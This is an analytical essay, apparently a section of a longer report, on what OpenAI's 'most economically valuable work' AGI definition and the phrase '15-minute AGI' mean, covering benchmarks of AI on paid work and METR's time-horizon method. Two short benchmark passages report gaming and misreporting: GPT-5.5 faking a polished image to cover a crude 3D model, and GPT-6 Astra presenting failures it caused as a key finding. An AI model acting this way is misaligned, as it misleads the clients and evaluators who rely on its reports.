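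It would be odd to call driving software AGI, since it can do only one thing. No real occupation is that large, but the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs might qualify jointly. None of them would be general in the older sense. (Press reports sometimes quote the definition in the singular, which removes this reading.)

Counting tasks instead of occupations also makes a large difference. A system that could do eight of the ten tasks in every job would cover 80% of tasks but no complete occupation. Employers would still need a person for the other two tasks, such as calming an angry client and deciding what to work on next.

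OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whose work counts. Measuring work by wages gives little weight to work in poor countries and none to unpaid work such as looking after one's own children, while measuring it by hours gives both a great deal of weight. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in a job or the best one, which is the same choice of comparison group that Morris and colleagues had to make. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses a similar definition but requires only work "at or above human level", so a tie would qualify.

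Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject weighting by economic size. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to have the most impact. This is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it would be circular as a reading of "most economically valuable work" because it gives the most weight to the work that AI is likely to do.

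The largest ambiguity is probably whether physical work counts. Most definitions of AGI don't require a body, but OpenAI's phrase doesn't exclude jobs like plumbing or nursing, so some people add an exception. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks only whether an AI can match most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. He admits that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

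If physical work does count, it also matters whether a system only has to be able to do the work or must actually be used for it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that about 80% of all job tasks, weighted by working time, are "exposed" to either robots or language models. But robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. "Exposed" is a weaker standard than "outperformed", so the 80% does not mean that machines already meet OpenAI's definition. Still, the gap between 80% and 0.3% gives an idea of how much the answer depends on whether ability is enough.

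Ability seems the better reading, and Morris and colleagues chose it for their levels. OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy, which most of the other definitions leave out or measure separately. A system that gave better legal advice than any lawyer but needed a person to tell it what to look at next would not meet OpenAI's definition, because it would not be autonomous enough.

### The moving target

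Even if everyone agreed on a unit, "economically valuable" would still be a problem, because the value of work depends partly on who can do it. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, A worth 60 and B worth 40. An AI system learns to do A better than people but cannot do B. It can do most of the work by value (60%), so it qualifies as AGI. Then competition between AI suppliers cuts the price of A by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, A is now worth 6 and B is still worth 40. The system now covers only 6 of 46, or 13%, so it no longer qualifies, even though its abilities have not changed.

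More generally, let $s$ be the share of the original value that the system takes over, and $p$ the fraction of the old price that remains. At the new prices, the system covers

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1 - s)}$$

of the total. This is more than half only if $s$ is greater than $1/(1+p)$. When prices fall by 90%, $p$ is 0.1, and the system has to take over 91% of the original value before it covers "most" of the current value. When prices fall by 99%, it has to take over 99%. A cheap and successful system would therefore not count as AGI until there was hardly any work left for people to do.

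The arithmetic assumes that people don't buy more of A when it becomes cheap. If they bought more than about seven times as much, A would again be worth over half of the total. That could happen with translation, since there are many documents that nobody currently pays to translate, but it is less likely with tax returns.

Prices and demand may already be shifting like this on Upwork, a freelancing website. The data firm Vollna analyzed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen by 32% for writing and 20% for translation, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher than a year earlier, but the average income per contract was 13% lower. AI may not be the only cause, since postings fell in eleven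 of the twelve main categories. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, although AI-related projects had larger budgets.

Fixing the list of work at a past date solves the problem in the example. Statisticians do the same when they measure inflation with a fixed list of goods. If AGI meant outperforming people at most of the work that was economically valuable in 2018, when OpenAI published its charter, A would keep its weight of 60 however cheap it became.

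But a fixed basket leaves out every job that people invent later, including those that exist because of AI, such as checking its output. It also keeps work that nobody wants any more. If the basket came from a time when most people farmed, a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might count as AGI. Updating the basket every few years would help, but each update would bring the original problem back all at once.

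One could also count current work at the price a person would charge, but that overstates the system's share. If people bought ten times as much A because its price had fallen, A would be worth 600 at human prices, and the system would cover 600 out of 640, or 94%, even though nobody would have bought that much A at the old price. A basket with a stated date is probably the best of these fixes, but OpenAI's definition doesn't include one.

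### A definition in a contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on this definition. Microsoft began its partnership with OpenAI in 2019 with a $1 billion investment, and their contract allowed OpenAI to withhold later technology from Microsoft once OpenAI had built AGI. Siegler's *The Endless Rebranding of AI* quotes Steven Levy's Wired report on how this clause worked. First, OpenAI's board had to determine that a new model was AGI as defined in the company's charter, which Microsoft could contest only in court. Second, the board had to determine that the model was "sufficient AGI", meaning that it could generate enough profit to reward Microsoft and the other investors, upwards of $100 billion. OpenAI only had to provide evidence that the model would earn this money, not actually earn it first. Microsoft had to agree to the second determination but could not unreasonably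 refuse.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded to Levy in 2023 that the standards were vague, and said, "It gives our board a lot of control." Siegler adds that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own work on AGI, so the vagueness affected what Microsoft's researchers could do.

The profit threshold looks like an attempt to make the clause more definite. A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do. A narrow system that discovered a series of very successful drugs might earn $100 billion. A system that could do every office job might earn much less if three competitors released equally good ones in the same month, because they would undercut each other. This is the same problem as with A and B, except that the fall in price now affects whether a contract applies.

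The companies amended the agreement in late 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI, because an independent panel would have had to confirm it (iClarified, 2026). A panel makes a self-interested declaration less likely, but its members would still have had to interpret the same words. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

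Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again, for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

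Willison reads that last phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft agrees. They seem to be right, since the licence and the payments now run to fixed dates, even though the two companies had strong reasons to find a workable test of AGI.

### How well does AI do paid work?

Researchers can still measure part of what the charter describes by giving AI systems paid work, or something close to it, and comparing their output with that of professionals. Scores on such tests vary widely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares three of them.

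OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest of these benchmarks. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to send a client a quote that meets international standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts then compare the AI's output with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

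In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Several generations of models have come out since, so this score no longer shows how well the best systems perform. Another version, GPT-5.2 on its highest setting, illustrates the wording problem. It won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, so it was at least as good as a professional on most of the tasks (71%) but outperformed the professional on exactly half, which falls just short of "most".

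The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real projects that clients had already paid freelancers on Upwork to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth over $140,000 in total. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. Judges must be able to assess the results by looking or listening, so the projects lean towards design, animation, architecture and audio. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold.

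The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher rates for newer models, with 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July, when the figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

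The Center for AI Safety also improved the harness, so not all of this increase comes from better models. Each system now gets a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the first one's work until the second agent approves it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word. These choices are sensible if the aim is to find out what AI can do, but they make it hard to say how much better Fable 5 is than the models of 2025.

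The charter leaves out cost. If every attempt used the full $150 budget and about one in six succeeded, each acceptable result would cost around $950 in computing, compared with the average of about $600 that clients paid freelancers. The actual computing cost must be lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the cap so that most projects would finish below it. But a client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

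That checking is harder than it looks. For the ring and the other projects with 3D models, a judge has to open the files in the right program and look at the geometry. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human judges on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

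Epoch AI has been testing whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work had faults that would have led Epoch to reject it or send it back if it had come from an employee.

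Some of the faults were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a graphic too cluttered to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

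| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts prefer the AI's output or call it a tie | 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
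| Epoch AI's own work | Research, writing, data analysis and design | The work meets every requirement for an employee | None of six models on any task; 82% of requirements on average for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

### Why the scores disagree

The tests cover different work. Models are better at text and spreadsheets than at animation or architectural drawings, so GDPval suits them better than the Remote Labor Index does. Task length explains less than one might expect. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on the projects that took people longest, which complicates any measure based on task length. APEX-Agents, the third test that Brand and Burnham review, uses banking, consulting and law tasks that take only about two hours. Yet the best model in February 2026 scored 30% on it, compared with a best score of 74% on GDPval.

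One likely reason is that APEX-Agents requires the system to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, whereas GDPval supplies only the relevant material. APEX-Agents task writers also revised their tasks to make them harder for AI, so the 30% result may understate how well AI would do at ordinary office work.

Results also depend heavily on the standard for success. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a system has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet 90% of the requirements on average, but all ten only about 35% of the time. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, the leading model averages 77.4%, presumably with partial credit, but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. So Epoch's 82% is compatible with its verdict that no model passed anything. An employer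 who has to check and correct everything will care more about the pass rate, while one who only wants a good first draft may care more about the average score.

GDPval's experts choose which of two finished pieces of work they prefer, without applying a list of requirements. It is unclear whether they judge as a paying client would or favor the one that looks more polished. An AI's report could look better than a professional's and still contain an error that a client would discover a month later.

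All three tests in Brand and Burnham's review are also limited because the system gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. Most jobs also require people to clarify what the client wants, discover mistakes in the brief and remember what they learned for next time. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a system with a perfect score would change office jobs without eliminating them. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do. Epoch's tests of AI on its own work come closer to real conditions, but they cover one small organisation whose staff mostly do research and communicate it.

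Epoch's test also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but the score then leaves out work the models have already taken over, so it will understate how much of Epoch's original work they can do.

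None of these results shows that a system meets OpenAI's definition, even ignoring physical work. They are better evidence that the systems tested did not meet it at the time. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should be able to complete more than one freelance project in six, unless multimedia work is very unrepresentative. It may be, so Epoch's result is perhaps stronger evidence, since research and writing are among the things language models do best.

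### A test that resembles a job

Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which would deal with several of these problems. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

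Andrew Ng worries that companies will claim to have reached AGI by quietly lowering the standard for it. He reports meeting school students who avoid certain subjects because they think AGI will make them pointless, and chief executives who plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two. He would be pleased if every system failed his proposed test, since that might lower expectations before they cause a crash in funding. He also thinks that developers end up adjusting their models to any fixed set of questions, even if only indirectly. His test would let the judge ask anything, as in the original Turing test, but would not require the system to pass for human. In one competition based on the Turing test, programs did well partly by imitating typing errors.

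Running the test over several days matters most, because a system that forgets everything between sessions could do very well on GDPval but would have trouble on its second day at the call centre. The feedback would also show whether the system improves with practice, which most tests of paid work don't measure.

Passing once would prove little about generality, however. An excellent call centre agent that can do nothing else would pass if the judge happened to choose that job. A judge who may choose any job could also look for one that the system does badly, and this would be easy to find because current AI has uneven abilities.

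Drawing the jobs at random would help with both problems, and only a few would be needed. A system that could do only half of all computer-based jobs would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five random ones, so five passes would be fairly strong evidence that it could do most of them. But somebody would have to draw the jobs from a list and decide whether a job's chance of selection should depend on its wages, the number of people who do it, or neither.

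## What could "15-minute AGI" mean?

Andrew Ng's test lasts several days because some weaknesses only show up over time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had already made time part of the definition of AGI. In his 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he argued that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as AI approaches it, and proposed a continuous scale instead. On this scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only time t for the task. "15-minute AGI" sounds like a point on this scale, but people who use the phrase without Ngo's definition in mind may mean something else by "15 minutes".

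### Ngo's scale

Ngo gives examples for six lengths of time:

| Time the experts get | What the AI must do better than most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in a picture, spot an ungrammatical sentence, say what happens if you push a string |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, use common sense, look up facts, justify an opinion, blur an image in Photoshop |
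| 1 hour | Sit an exam, write a short article, diagnose a patient, give a legal opinion, do therapy, run errands online, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Write an insightful essay, negotiate a business deal, get good at a new game or program, develop an app, run an experiment, review a scientific paper, summarise a book |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise a large project, become proficient in a new field, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery |
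| 1 year | Basically everything |

Some projects take people much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, but Ngo thinks people can almost always split them into parts that don't require an overview of the whole. One reader replied that it takes more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. If an AI could do every existing job but not learn new ones, people would still be needed whenever a new profession appeared. This objection seems right, because learning a profession is hard to split up when the later years build on the earlier ones.

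The time limit applies only to the people. The AI can take any amount of time and run any number of copies of itself. Ngo ignores computing power because he expects that an AI that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's supply. So t-AGI describes an AI's ability without specifying what it costs an employer to use.

Ngo extends the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Another reader pointed out that nobody could run that comparison. Even for a group of one, the extended definition is stricter than the original, because the AI has to beat any person, not just most experts.

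The scale is only useful if longer tasks are generally harder for AI, and Ngo gives several reasons to expect this. Staying coherent for long is difficult even for people, although he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. The longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles its training data. Training on long tasks also takes much more computing power, and each attempt takes more time, so developers collect less data. Current model designs may also be inherently bad at long tasks, but Ngo gives this little weight because he expects developers to fix it.

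One reader doubted that early humans needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that they had to plan months ahead to choose where to live and hunt. The first replied that people have had only about 50,000 years to evolve since they became capable of abstract planning. If so, people's difficulty with long projects is weak evidence of how hard such projects will be for AI.

Ngo's dates don't fit together very well. In the post, he thought that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and "a couple of years off" from 1-hour AGIs, which puts 1-hour AGI around 2025. In a reply, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, starting from one second. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, or nearly three factors of ten. At this rate, 15-minute AGI would arrive in late 2027 and 1-hour AGI in 2028. He called the rate a rough ballpark and said someone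 might persuade him to double or halve it.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then accelerate. He thought an AI that could do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) would soon generalise to much longer ones and automate a large part of AI research. His median date for this was 2026. On this view, a system that could do almost everything an expert can do in 15 minutes would be little more than one doubling of t away from drastically faster progress.

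### Fifteen minutes on Ngo's definition

Ngo's definition leaves three things to specify: what counts as most cognitive tasks, what counts as most experts, and the time t. He compares AI with experts because he thinks it makes little sense to talk about beating "most humans" at chess or coding when most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. He doubts that the exact threshold matters. If "most" means more than half in both places, a 15-minute AGI could lose to every expert at 49% of tasks.

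To see what this implies, take each task separately and find the longest time limit at which the AI still beats most experts. Call it $T_i$ for task $i$. Extra time shouldn't make an expert's work worse, so the AI also wins at every shorter limit. The system is then a t-AGI if

$$T_i \ge t \quad \text{for more than half of all tasks } i$$

A system's place on the scale is roughly the median of the $T_i$. Suppose there are only five tasks and the longest limits are one second, two minutes, 20 minutes, one day and one month. The median is 20 minutes, so this system is a 15-minute AGI, even though it loses at one task to experts who get two seconds. One reader asked Ngo how to classify such an uneven system, and another suggested much the same answer, adding that someone would first have to specify what counts as a cognitive task.

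The calculation uses the same list of tasks for every time limit, whereas Ngo's examples change as the limit gets longer. A fixed list leads to silly comparisons, such as almost any chatbot beating a novelist who gets 15 minutes to write a novel. It seems more sensible to count only tasks that an expert can finish to a useful standard in about 15 minutes. But then a 15-minute AGI might not be a 1-second AGI, because it could be good at drafting letters and bad at recognising objects.

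Ngo gives no examples for 15 minutes. These would be reasonable ones:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Office work | Find out why two versions of a budget have different totals; arrange a meeting between three busy people by email; answer a complaint after reading the customer's order history |
| Perception | Compare photos of a flat with the inventory and list what is damaged; note who promised what in a noisy recording of a meeting; count the customers entering a shop in ten minutes of video |
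| Conversation | Calm an angry caller and agree on a refund; take a patient's medical history; teach a child to add fractions and check that the child has understood |
| Learning a new game | Read a page of rules for an unfamiliar card game and play a sensible hand; work out the controls and the aim of a small video game without instructions; adapt to an opponent's habits in a bluffing game |

If these twelve tasks were the whole list, the AI would have to beat most experts at seven of them. It could fail all three perception tasks, the phone call, and the fractions lesson and still count as a 15-minute AGI, which most people would not expect from the name.

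It is also unclear what the experts are supposed to know. An employee who has dealt with the customer before can answer the complaint better than an equally skilled freelancer who only has the file, so an AI might beat the freelancer but not the employee. Nobody is an expert at a game they have never seen, so the AI would have to be compared with experienced players of similar games. AI may already be strong at unfamiliar games. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on those in ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' harness, and 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI that improved its memory.

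The definition is demanding because it requires beating most experts in many different fields. No person beats most tax advisers, most nurses and most chess players under equal conditions, so no person would be a t-AGI for any t if the time limit applied to both sides. But the limit applies only to the experts, so a patient amateur with years to study each problem might qualify. Mollick's definition also compares AI with most experts, but it is harder to meet because the experts can take as long as they need.

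### Other things the minutes could count

No company appears to have launched a product called "15-minute AGI", and it isn't clear that any one person coined the phrase, so it is best treated as a type of claim. The most similar phrase is the title of Anson Ho's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The research group METR had just found that the best model could do roughly hour-long software tasks about half the time. Ho asked why people were still writing their own emails, when most emails take far less than an hour. He had seen some people on Twitter conclude that AI could do most of what people can do in an hour, and he warned against that conclusion.

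Someone who calls an agent "15-minute AGI" could mean any of these:

- **Ngo's sense.** The agent beats most experts who get 15 minutes, at most cognitive tasks.
- **Time horizon.** On one particular set of tasks, the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time, when the task takes a skilled person 15 minutes.
- **Run time.** The agent can work for 15 minutes without help.
- **Speed.** The agent finishes in 15 minutes what takes people longer.

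Suppose a coding agent is tested on a set of typical programming tasks. It succeeds on half of those that would take a programmer 15 minutes, and it usually needs about three minutes for each. It can work on a large job for six hours without help, but the result is rarely usable. It can convert 400 old files to a new format in 15 minutes, which would take a programmer about 13 hours at two minutes per file. It can't hold a phone conversation and is poor at almost everything except code.

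| Claim about this agent | True? |
|---|---|
| It is a 15-minute AGI in Ngo's sense | No. It is good at only one kind of work |
| It has a 50% time horizon of 15 minutes | Yes, on these programming tasks |
| It has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes | No. It reaches 80% only on shorter tasks |
| It can work for 15 minutes without help | Yes, and for much longer |
| It finishes in 15 minutes what takes people longer | Yes for converting files, no for most difficult bugs |

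A system could also be a 15-minute AGI in Ngo's sense but fail the run-time test. For example, it might beat most experts at most 15-minute tasks but always finish within 30 seconds.

The choice of success rate alone can change the number of minutes a lot. Ho notes that one model had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%. One company could therefore advertise "one-hour AGI" and another "15-minute AGI" from identical results.

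Run time is probably the easiest reading to confuse with the others, since "works for 15 minutes" sounds like "does 15 minutes of work". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects this interpretation of its figures and says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is five times as fast could do 75 minutes' worth of human work in 15 minutes, while one that gets stuck might do none. Replit (2025) announced that its app-building agent could work autonomously for up to 200 minutes, which describes how long the agent could run but not how difficult a job it could finish.

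Speed is the weakest claim of the four because it doesn't imply breadth. A payroll program does in seconds what would take a clerk a week. The file conversion in the example also doesn't give the agent a 13-hour time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could easily share the work.

Even explanations of Ngo's framework mix up these quantities. The AISafety.info entry *What is the t-AGI framework?* gives the correct definition, but then describes a 1-second AGI as one that beats an expert when both get one second. METR found that time horizons double every seven months, and the entry treats this as the time needed to get from a t-AGI to a 2t-AGI. It therefore concludes that the 1-minute AGIs of mid-2025 were a few years away from 1-hour AGI, which is about how long six doublings would take. But METR had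 already measured a time horizon of about an hour by then, so if the two quantities were the same, 1-hour AGI would already have existed.

### Are longer tasks really harder?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed Ngo on tasks that people can do quickly only after long preparation. The physicist Ed Witten can answer many questions about string theory in a second, but he relies on intuitions he built up over decades. Byrnes himself spent a month or two working out how to think about a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After that, he could immediately list the consequences of a design change that nobody had suggested before, but timing only his answer would leave out the preparation.

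Byrnes preferred to ask how many months of training a smart graduate with no background in the field would need for a task, though he replaced the graduate with someone who had read the whole internet. Ngo objected that a graduate needs no training to finish a long video game, summarise a book or plan an event for a month, and the AI of 2023 could do none of these. He also thought that his framework already covered the lidar, because developing it is a one-month task and so requires a 1-month AGI. He considered it unfair to compare an AI with an expert only on the exact thing the expert has been studying, since GPT-4 would probably know things about lidar that the expert didn't.

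Byrnes then suggested asking Witten to pose a question that no AI could answer. Ngo replied that an AI could pose one that no human could answer in a second. Byrnes thought the time limit was cheating, since his own challenge gave the AI unlimited time, but Ngo considered the limit essential. His reply is consistent with the definition, but it doesn't much help someone choose between an AI and an experienced engineer who already has the intuitions.

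Their other disagreement was about tasks that really do take a long time. Byrnes pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book would take a person about a month, yet might soon be easy for AI, partly because different copies can read different chapters. But he thought language models would never be able to do a month of original research on lidar. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think. He also expected AI to take significantly longer to beat an expert's summary of the book than to write a passable one, because an expert who spent a month on it would explore how its ideas connect.

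Ngo is right that a longer time limit also raises the standard. But this makes his framework difficult to test, because when a critic finds a long task that AI does easily, a defender can always reply that the expert's version would be better. METR's rule about tasks that people can easily split up seems a better answer to the book example. Accepting that rule also means accepting part of Byrnes's point, since a task's difficulty then depends on how much each step relies on the earlier ones, and time is only a rough guide to that.

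Many short tasks are still hard for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. In a note on the limits of the time-horizon method, a METR researcher estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes (METR, 2026). Ngo's framework requires only "most" tasks, so these exceptions count against it only if there are very many of them.

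The framework would have a more serious problem if task length made little difference to whether AI succeeds. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from the labour market, found that success rates fall only gently as tasks get longer. If that is typical, a system that narrowly fails at 15 minutes may also narrowly fail at several hours, and a small improvement could move it a long way up the scale. However, the study mainly measures whether the output needed any human intervention, which is an easier standard than beating most experts. Length is a better guide on METR's software tasks, where *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that it tracks difficulty for AI well overall, with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes 15.

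### What happened to Ngo's predictions

Ngo also made predictions for the end of 2025, each of which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, build and distribute whole apps, write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books, generate coherent five-minute films, and beat any human at writing effective plans. Many of these predictions are hard to grade because there is no agreed test for a "publishable" book or a better peer review. The app prediction looks largely right, at least for simple apps, because tools like Replit's were building and testing them by September 2025.

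The prediction closest to "15-minute AGI" was that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. People bet play money on it in Manifold's prediction market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. The market's creator promised to judge it in January 2026 by inviting counterexamples, and resolved it as "no" on January 17. Scheduling a meeting by email would have counted as a computer task, but impersonating someone on a video call to their boss would not. One user suggested a small change to a table's filters, which the creator accepted as the right kind of task. The change had taken five to ten minutes but required knowledge of the company's code.

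"Any task" and "any human" are far stricter than the "most" in Ngo's own definition. If critics proposed 100 unrelated ten-minute tasks, an AI with a 99% chance of winning each one would have only a 37% chance of winning them all. Another user made a similar point about models from 2024, which completed about half of a set of 4-to-15-minute tasks. That figure was an average, but the question depended on the worst case. So the failed prediction doesn't prove that no system was a 10-minute AGI at the end of 2025.

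Other evidence suggests that AI roughly matched people on much shorter computer tasks. OSWorld tests whether a system can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen. According to Ho, people score about 73% on it and take a median of under two minutes per task. The best AI score by the end of 2025 was between 70% and 80%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* Matching the average person on two-minute tasks is much easier than beating everyone on ten-minute ones. The median task in the 2026 version takes about 1.6 hours (Import AI (2026)), so neither version provides much evidence about 15-minute tasks in particular.

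Ngo's optimism was common. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor collected and graded other people's forecasts and found that most of the ones about 2025 had overestimated AI. However, people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish a forecast.

He had also listed tasks the best humans would still do better, including writing novels and "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". In mid-January 2026, the head of the coding company Cursor announced that a swarm of AI agents had worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention, and that the result "kind of works". Goldman (2026) remarks that nobody would have talked about a half-working browser if human engineers had built it. The agents did work for multiple days, but a browser that only kind of works is weak evidence that they could pursue a plan robustly.

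## Does a measured 15-minute time horizon make a system 15-minute AGI?

Researchers have measured the time horizon more carefully than anything else the minutes in "15-minute AGI" could count. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, credits Ngo with the idea of expressing AI ability in human working time, and METR with making it measurable. But METR adopted only the unit. Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR checks whether a model can finish certain software tasks. A system can therefore have a measured horizon of 15 minutes, or even several days, without being a 15-minute AGI.

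### How METR gets from tasks to a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR measures time horizons on a set of tasks. The original 170 came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 short new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number to 228, including 31 that take people an estimated eight hours or more. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals a new fault, so the person has to remember what they have already tried.

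METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR says they average about five years of relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two people, this means multiplying their times and taking the square root, so 30 minutes and two hours give one hour (an ordinary average would give 75 minutes). For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.

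METR next tries the model on a small practice set to choose a suitable harness, then runs it six times on every task in the main set, for a total of more than a thousand attempts. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR calculates anything.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

- $t$ is the length of the task, in human time.
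- $p(t)$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of that length.
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $t = h$, the bottom of the fraction is 2, so the chance is one half.
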